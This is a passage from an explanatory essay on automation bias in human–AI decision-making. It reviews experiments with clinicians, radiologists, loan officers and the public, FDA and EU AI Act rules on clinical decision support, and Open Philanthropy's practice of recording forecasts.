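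The researchers also made some versions of the AI blatantly biased. One gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Biased versions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps did not help them recover it. To benefit from a heatmap, clinicians had to understand what it showed and realise that the highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

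The radiologists in Milan, by contrast, followed altered categories about half as often when they had a heatmap. They specialized in the type of scan they were reading. The researchers had also altered the AI's category themselves, so the heatmap may still have matched the AI's original answer and exposed the change. A heatmap might not expose a mistake the AI made itself.

Language models give explanations in words, which are easier to understand than heatmaps but may also be more persuasive. Khanna and colleagues gave half of the medical students in their experiment GPT-4o's reasons along with its advice. The reasons raised the percentage that students gave to the right drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when it was wrong. Because the AI was right most of the time, the reasons raised the average by 3.3 percentage points.

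The effect depended heavily on whether the student had initially favoured the right drug:

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped most when students had been wrong and got good advice, and did the most harm when students had been right and got bad advice. Even without an explanation, the latter group lost most of their confidence in the right drug, although they had put their own predictions into numbers only minutes earlier.

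Khanna and colleagues argue that this happens because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. A human adviser who is unsure may hesitate, and listeners can take that as a warning. If students judge the AI by how convincing its reasons sound, they will trust it more whether its answer is right or wrong.

The students still had good reason to rely on the AI. In an earlier test, they had answered 61.7% of similar questions correctly, compared with 73.4% for the AI. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's first choice every time would have averaged about 73%, slightly more than the 72.1% averaged by the most accurate group. So explanations helped overall partly by encouraging students to copy an AI that was more accurate than they were, and they might make a more skilled doctor less accurate overall.

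The researchers expected probabilities to limit the harm from misleading explanations, but report that probabilities increased it. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw one recommendation. However, students who saw probabilities were more accurate without explanations. Even with explanations, they gave the right drug 11.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 7.3% for students who saw one recommendation and its explanation. As a share of accuracy without explanations, the losses were similar, at 36% and 30%.

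### The law in the United States and the European Union

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but Congress has exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The third limits the kind of output the software can produce. The fourth, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, requires that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so most of the AI in the radiology experiments would still be regulated.

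In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, so a developer couldn't avoid regulation by replacing a recommendation with a probability. The FDA dropped that statement in January 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that software can now qualify for the exemption if, for example, it predicts future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking history and other established data. The software would lose the exemption if it used unvalidated data or predicted an event that was about to happen.

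The FDA also relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. It still considers such software to fail the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA Law Blog notes that the agency could later reverse this policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't explained how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

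Whether only one option is appropriate often depends on values as well as medical facts. For a patient with a 2.5% risk of cancer, a developer who accepts NICE's 3% threshold might consider waiting the only appropriate option. A doctor who is more worried about missing a cancer might disagree. If the developer's view prevails, the software can display one recommendation without being regulated, and the doctor may never learn that there was a choice. The requirement that she can review the basis for the recommendation would help only if that basis included the threshold.

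Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be kept aware of automation bias. This duty applies whether the system provides information or recommendations, so a developer can't avoid it by displaying only a score. But awareness may not be enough if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training can't prevent the bias.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Khanna and colleagues describe this as a mandate for explanations, and argue that the law should let developers withhold explanations that are likely to mislead. But the wording they quote is less strict. A developer might satisfy it by stating clearly what a score predicts and how often it is wrong, without giving reasons for each answer.

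None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. An amendment to the Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding whether to send police or medical help to an emergency call. The later date is for AI in products certain other EU safety laws already cover.

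## Does stating a prediction first make people use AI better?

If people follow an AI's mistakes because they haven't noticed their own prediction, having them write it down before they see the AI's should help. Several experiments have used a similar procedure, in which participants record an estimate for a case, see the AI's estimate, and can then revise their own.

### Weight on advice

Researchers measure how far people move with the weight on advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the AI's estimate that someone covers:

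weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the family doctor puts the cancer risk of the man with the changed bowel habit at 2%. She then sees an AI's estimate of 8% and revises hers to 3.5%. She has moved 1.5 of the 6 percentage points between her first estimate and the AI's, so she gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its figure. Even a weight of 0.25 takes her estimate over NICE's 3% threshold for referral, so she should now refer him.

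The weight doesn't show whether she changed her prediction by the right amount, which depends on how accurate the AI is and whether it has already used what she knows.

### Predicting before seeing the algorithm

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 Americans recruited online to estimate the chance that defendants released before trial would miss court or be rearrested. Each participant read 40 short profiles and answered in steps of 10%. Some never saw an algorithm's estimate of that chance, while others saw it alongside the profile, in some cases with an explanation or already filled in as the default answer. One group made a prediction alone, then saw the algorithm's and could revise their own.

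The group that predicted first did best in the bail task and in a second experiment, in which 732 people estimated the risk that borrowers would default. But people still did worse than the algorithm. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error, so a prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble (1 − 0.3²) and 0.51 if he doesn't (1 − 0.7²). In the bail task, the average score was 0.768 for participants across all the groups and 0.803 for the algorithm.

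Neither score is impressive. About 32% of these defendants missed court or were rearrested, so someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the procedure with the same set of defendants and 1,096 new participants. People who predicted first and then always saw the algorithm's estimate scored 0.770, compared with 0.719 for people who never saw it and about 0.80 for the algorithm. They gained about three-fifths of what they could have gained by copying the algorithm's estimates. Their average weight on advice was only 0.32.

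Despite that low weight, people can still move a long way from an estimate they have written down. Other groups in the experiment also predicted first, but saw the algorithm's estimate only some of the time. When it appeared at random, their average weight on it was 0.77. Perhaps they took its appearance as a sign that they had made a mistake, or had not got used to ignoring it.

The best practical results came from a second algorithm that used each participant's first prediction to estimate whether showing the advice would help. It showed the advice for 37% of predictions, and participants scored 0.781. This design works only if people predict first, because the algorithm needs that prediction as input. However, every group in Noti and Chen's experiment predicted before seeing any advice, so the experiment can't show whether predicting first is better than seeing the advice immediately.

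Noti and Chen also reanalyzed the earlier bail data. In 36% of cases, the participant's first prediction had been more accurate than the algorithm's, and seeing the algorithm's estimate then made it worse about a third of the time. This is partly a result of measuring accuracy against a single outcome. If a defendant turns up to court and stays out of trouble, a reckless guess of 0% risk counts as more accurate than a sensible 20%. A participant who moved from 0% to 20% would have become less accurate in that case, but the same change would make her more accurate across many similar defendants.

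### Deciding before seeing the AI

Other experiments asked people to commit to a choice rather than a probability. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

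Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they chose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion at once | 64% | 8% |
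| Used a design meant to make them think | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | (none to follow) | 49% |

The three designs reduced mistakes when the AI was wrong, but its wrong advice still did some harm. They didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with them and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that the designs made people slightly worse when it was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

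Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs. Waiting half a minute apparently worked about as well as choosing an answer first, so the benefit may have come from slowing down. People may also have formed an answer while they waited, as the researchers expected, but nobody recorded whether they did.

Professionals may behave differently from people looking at photographs of meals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists each read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings per image, the radiologists estimated how likely it was, marked it as present or absent, and noted whether they wanted a colleague's opinion. Eleven saw the AI's probabilities from the start, and eight saw them only after completing their own answers.

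Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who answered before seeing the flags reported 65%. The difference came almost entirely from non-urgent findings. For findings that needed immediate treatment, the figures were 67% and 65%.

Going first helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. On the findings that radiologists were least likely to disagree about, where the correct answers are most reliable, the accuracy figures were:

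| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, 90% for those who answered before seeing it, and 94% for the AI alone. Fogliato and colleagues had too few radiologists to reliably detect differences this small.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a range of skin conditions. Each person judged 12 images. In half of the experimental conditions, people saw the AI's answer first, and in the other half they saw it only after giving their own. Everyone answered twice, so that neither order gave people an extra chance to think.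 The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for either the public or the doctors.

Xu and colleagues did find signs that people deferred more when the AI went first. They called someone "deferential" if that person was correct only on images the AI had also got right. Among the public, the share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI went first, though this could have been due to chance. The largest rise among doctors was 19 points, in those who read a language model's explanations. But each of the eight conditions had only about 19 of the 153 doctors, so that rise represents three or four people.

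The label "deferential" also fits the doctors badly. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a doctor who never looked at the AI's answers would have about a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of misdiagnosing both of two images that the AI had got wrong, and would then probably count as deferential. For the public, who were right about 70% of the time without AI, the same calculation gives 9%.

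*Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026. Columbia DBMI, Xu's department, says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that clinicians who saw the AI first were "noticeably more likely to defer to it". The 2025 figures point in the same direction but don't support a claim that strong.

Answering first is clearly not enough to protect people, since the radiologists in Milan often gave up a correct category after recording it.

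### Deciding is not the same as predicting

A doctor who writes "no referral" before she sees an AI's risk score has committed to an action but may not have noticed the prediction behind it. If the score is then 5%, she may not know whether she disagrees, because she has no estimate of her own to compare it with. If she had written "2%", she could see at once that the AI's estimate was more than twice hers, and ask whether it reflected information she had missed.

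So a test of the hypothesis about unnoticed predictions would have to vary whether people state a prediction, and keep the timing of the AI's advice the same. None of these experiments did so:

| | What people recorded before seeing the AI | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | A probability | Whether people predicted before seeing the AI's estimate, and how it appeared |
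| Noti and Chen | A probability | Whether and when the AI's estimate appeared afterwards |
| Buçinca and colleagues | A choice | Choosing first, waiting or clicking, against seeing the AI at once |
| Fogliato and colleagues | A probability and a yes or no | Whether the AI appeared before or after |
| Xu and colleagues | A diagnosis and their confidence in it | Whether the AI appeared before or after |

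In the bail experiment, everyone had to give a probability in the end, even the people who saw the algorithm's estimate right away, so they all knew they were predicting. If those who predicted first did better, it must have been for another reason, such as having looked at the profile before the estimate could influence them.

AI can also easily sway people who have already stated a probability. When GPT-4o wrongly contradicted medical students who had favoured the right drug, they lost confidence in their choice. They might have lost even more if they hadn't written down a probability first, but every student did, so we can't tell.

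A better test would have all the doctors write something before seeing a risk score. One group would write whether they would refer the patient, another how likely they thought cancer was, and a third the patient's main symptoms. If stating a prediction helps, the second group should reject more of the wrong scores than the other groups without also rejecting more of the right ones.

### How going first can backfire

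The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and when the AI's flag or lack of one contradicted them, they changed their answer 5% of the time. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they would have done better by changing their answers more often. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

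However, some of those first answers may not have been predictions. The form was prefilled with "0%" and "no" for every finding. Radiologists spent a little over three minutes on each image, which is less than six seconds per finding, so they probably left many of these answers unchanged. An untouched "0%" looks like a confident prediction in the data, but the radiologist may not have thought about that finding.

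Asking people for many detailed predictions may also make some of their predictions worse. Kelly's (2015) dissertation, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people predicted the results of professional sports games. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at picking the winner than people who only had to pick the winner.

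Kelly ruled out tiredness, inattention and thinking too hard. The explanation that best fitted the data was that thinking about details brings facts to mind that are less useful, so people give less weight to the more useful ones, such as which team has won more games this season. A doctor who had to estimate the chances of cancer, polyps, bleeding and a complication from the examination might similarly give less weight to the patient's age. These experiments are a reason not to ask for extra predictions, but they aren't evidence against asking for the main one, because everyone in them predicted the winner.

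The extra step may also take time, though Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of a delay. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image. Those who saw the AI's figures from the start may have spent less time on their own reading and more on studying the figures. The radiologists' speeds varied so much, from about one minute per image to more than six, that the study could easily have missed a real delay.

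People may also dislike the procedure. The radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful than the others did. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants rated the three designs meant to make them think as more complex, and they tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted most. The three designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than others. If a hospital introduced such a step, the doctors who most needed it might rush through it.

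The most serious objection is that people sometimes defer too little to AI. The 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI far too little weight, as did the fact-checkers. If stating an estimate first lowers that weight further, it will prevent some automation bias but also lead people to ignore more of the AI's good advice.

### Training

Teaching doctors about AI seems a more natural remedy, and it takes no extra time with each patient. The 44 physicians in the trial that Sánchez described had received such teaching. According to the original paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they worked in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six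 cases and could consult ChatGPT.

Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which advice the physician had been offered. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

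Physicians still lost 14 points after 20 hours of training. Because both groups had taken the course, the result doesn't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 20 points, or the same 14.

In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT, but three of its recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red rating of each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

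Nobody asked these physicians to state a prediction first. They improved when they learned more about how far to trust the AI, which fits the view that people defer to AI sensibly given what they know, but know too little about when to trust it. But showing physicians a red light on a wrong answer is close to telling them it is wrong, so the trial may mainly show that four language models catch more errors than one.

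### Giving people less information

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) changed what the AI told people rather than how people thought. They told people only whether the AI's probability was above or below a threshold. People can decide better with this limited information if they would misuse the exact probability.

Suppose a loan officer approves a loan when she thinks the borrower is more likely than not to repay. She puts the chance at 35%, and the AI's score is 60%. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the officers' own impressions added nothing to the AI's score, so she should follow the score and approve. But if she averages the two, she gets 47.5% and refuses.

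Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50%, and that applicants with such scores average 75%. She averages 35% and 75% to get 55%, so she approves. Grouping this borderline applicant with stronger ones makes up for her giving the AI too little weight.

The same message can also do harm. If her impression is 10% and the AI's score is 95%, averaging gives 52.5% and she approves. If she knows only that the score is above the line, she averages 10% and 75%, gets 42.5%, and wrongly refuses. The position of the line therefore matters, and in Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory it goes roughly where someone who knew only the AI's score would change her decision, which is 50% in this example.

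They tested this with 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors, who earned ten cents for each loan they correctly approved or refused. Those told only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score itself, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster. Cutoffs at 30% and 70% worked less well. Over half of the participants preferred a simple message or no AI at all to the full score, and those who chose a simple message were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus for it.

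This remedy works by making people follow the AI more closely, while stating a prediction first tends to make them follow it less. Which one helps depends on whether people trust the AI too little or too much. The loan officers had nothing to add to the AI's score, but doctors often have something to add, such as a patient's frailty or a worried relative. These may matter more for one patient than another, and a doctor can't weigh them properly without knowing whether the AI's estimate was 51% or 99%.

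The line also reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. It belonged at 50% in the experiment because either mistake cost the officers ten cents. For bowel cancer, it would be at 3% under NICE's values, so telling a doctor only that her patient is "below the line" has the same drawback as a bare recommendation.

### Recording forecasts at a foundation

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, has made a habit of stating the predictions behind its decisions, without any AI. It began writing down numerical forecasts in early 2016, mostly about its grants. Its *Internal Forecasts* explains that the aim was to "pull out the implicit predictions" that were affecting decisions, and to check later how accurate they had been. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) that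 grant decisions depended crucially on uncertain and subjective judgments, including about what would happen if the organisation did not make a grant.

Staff investigating a grant fill in a table with a probability, an event that will clearly have happened or not, and a date. An example in the slides for Prieto's talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) gives an 80% chance that a research institute will hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by 1 July 2022. A last column stays blank until someone can score the prediction as true or false.

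By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had scored 743. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found that the scored predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened about 70% of the time. But events given a chance of 90% or more happened less often than predicted.

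The average squared error, or Brier score, was 0.217. Lower is better, but this isn't much better than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%. Good calibration alone doesn't make predictions useful. If 60% of the events happened, someone who said "60%" every time would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but their predictions wouldn't distinguish promising grants from poor ones. Prieto concluded that the staff had more room to improve at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and these were not clearly more accurate than longer ones.

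We can't tell from the review whether forecasting led to better grants, because it didn't compare them with grants made without forecasts. Nearly half of the predictions that were due had no score yet, and the scored ones may not be typical. Staff who badly want a grant approved also have a reason to write "90%" when they believe the chance is 75%, which could explain some of the overconfidence at the top of the scale.

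GiveWell, which evaluates charities, did a similar review of 198 forecasts that had come due, out of 660 it made between 2021 and 2023. It considered its score reasonable but thought its forecasting still needed a lot of work.

These records show staff their own predictions next to what happened, which doctors and hiring managers rarely get to see. A hospital could do the same by asking doctors for one probability when they decide whether to refer a patient, and showing them the outcomes a year later. But a blank table like Open Philanthropy's captures only the predictions people think to write down. Someone who assumes without noticing that a charity's director will stay for the length of the grant won't enter a forecast about it unless the form asks about it specifically.
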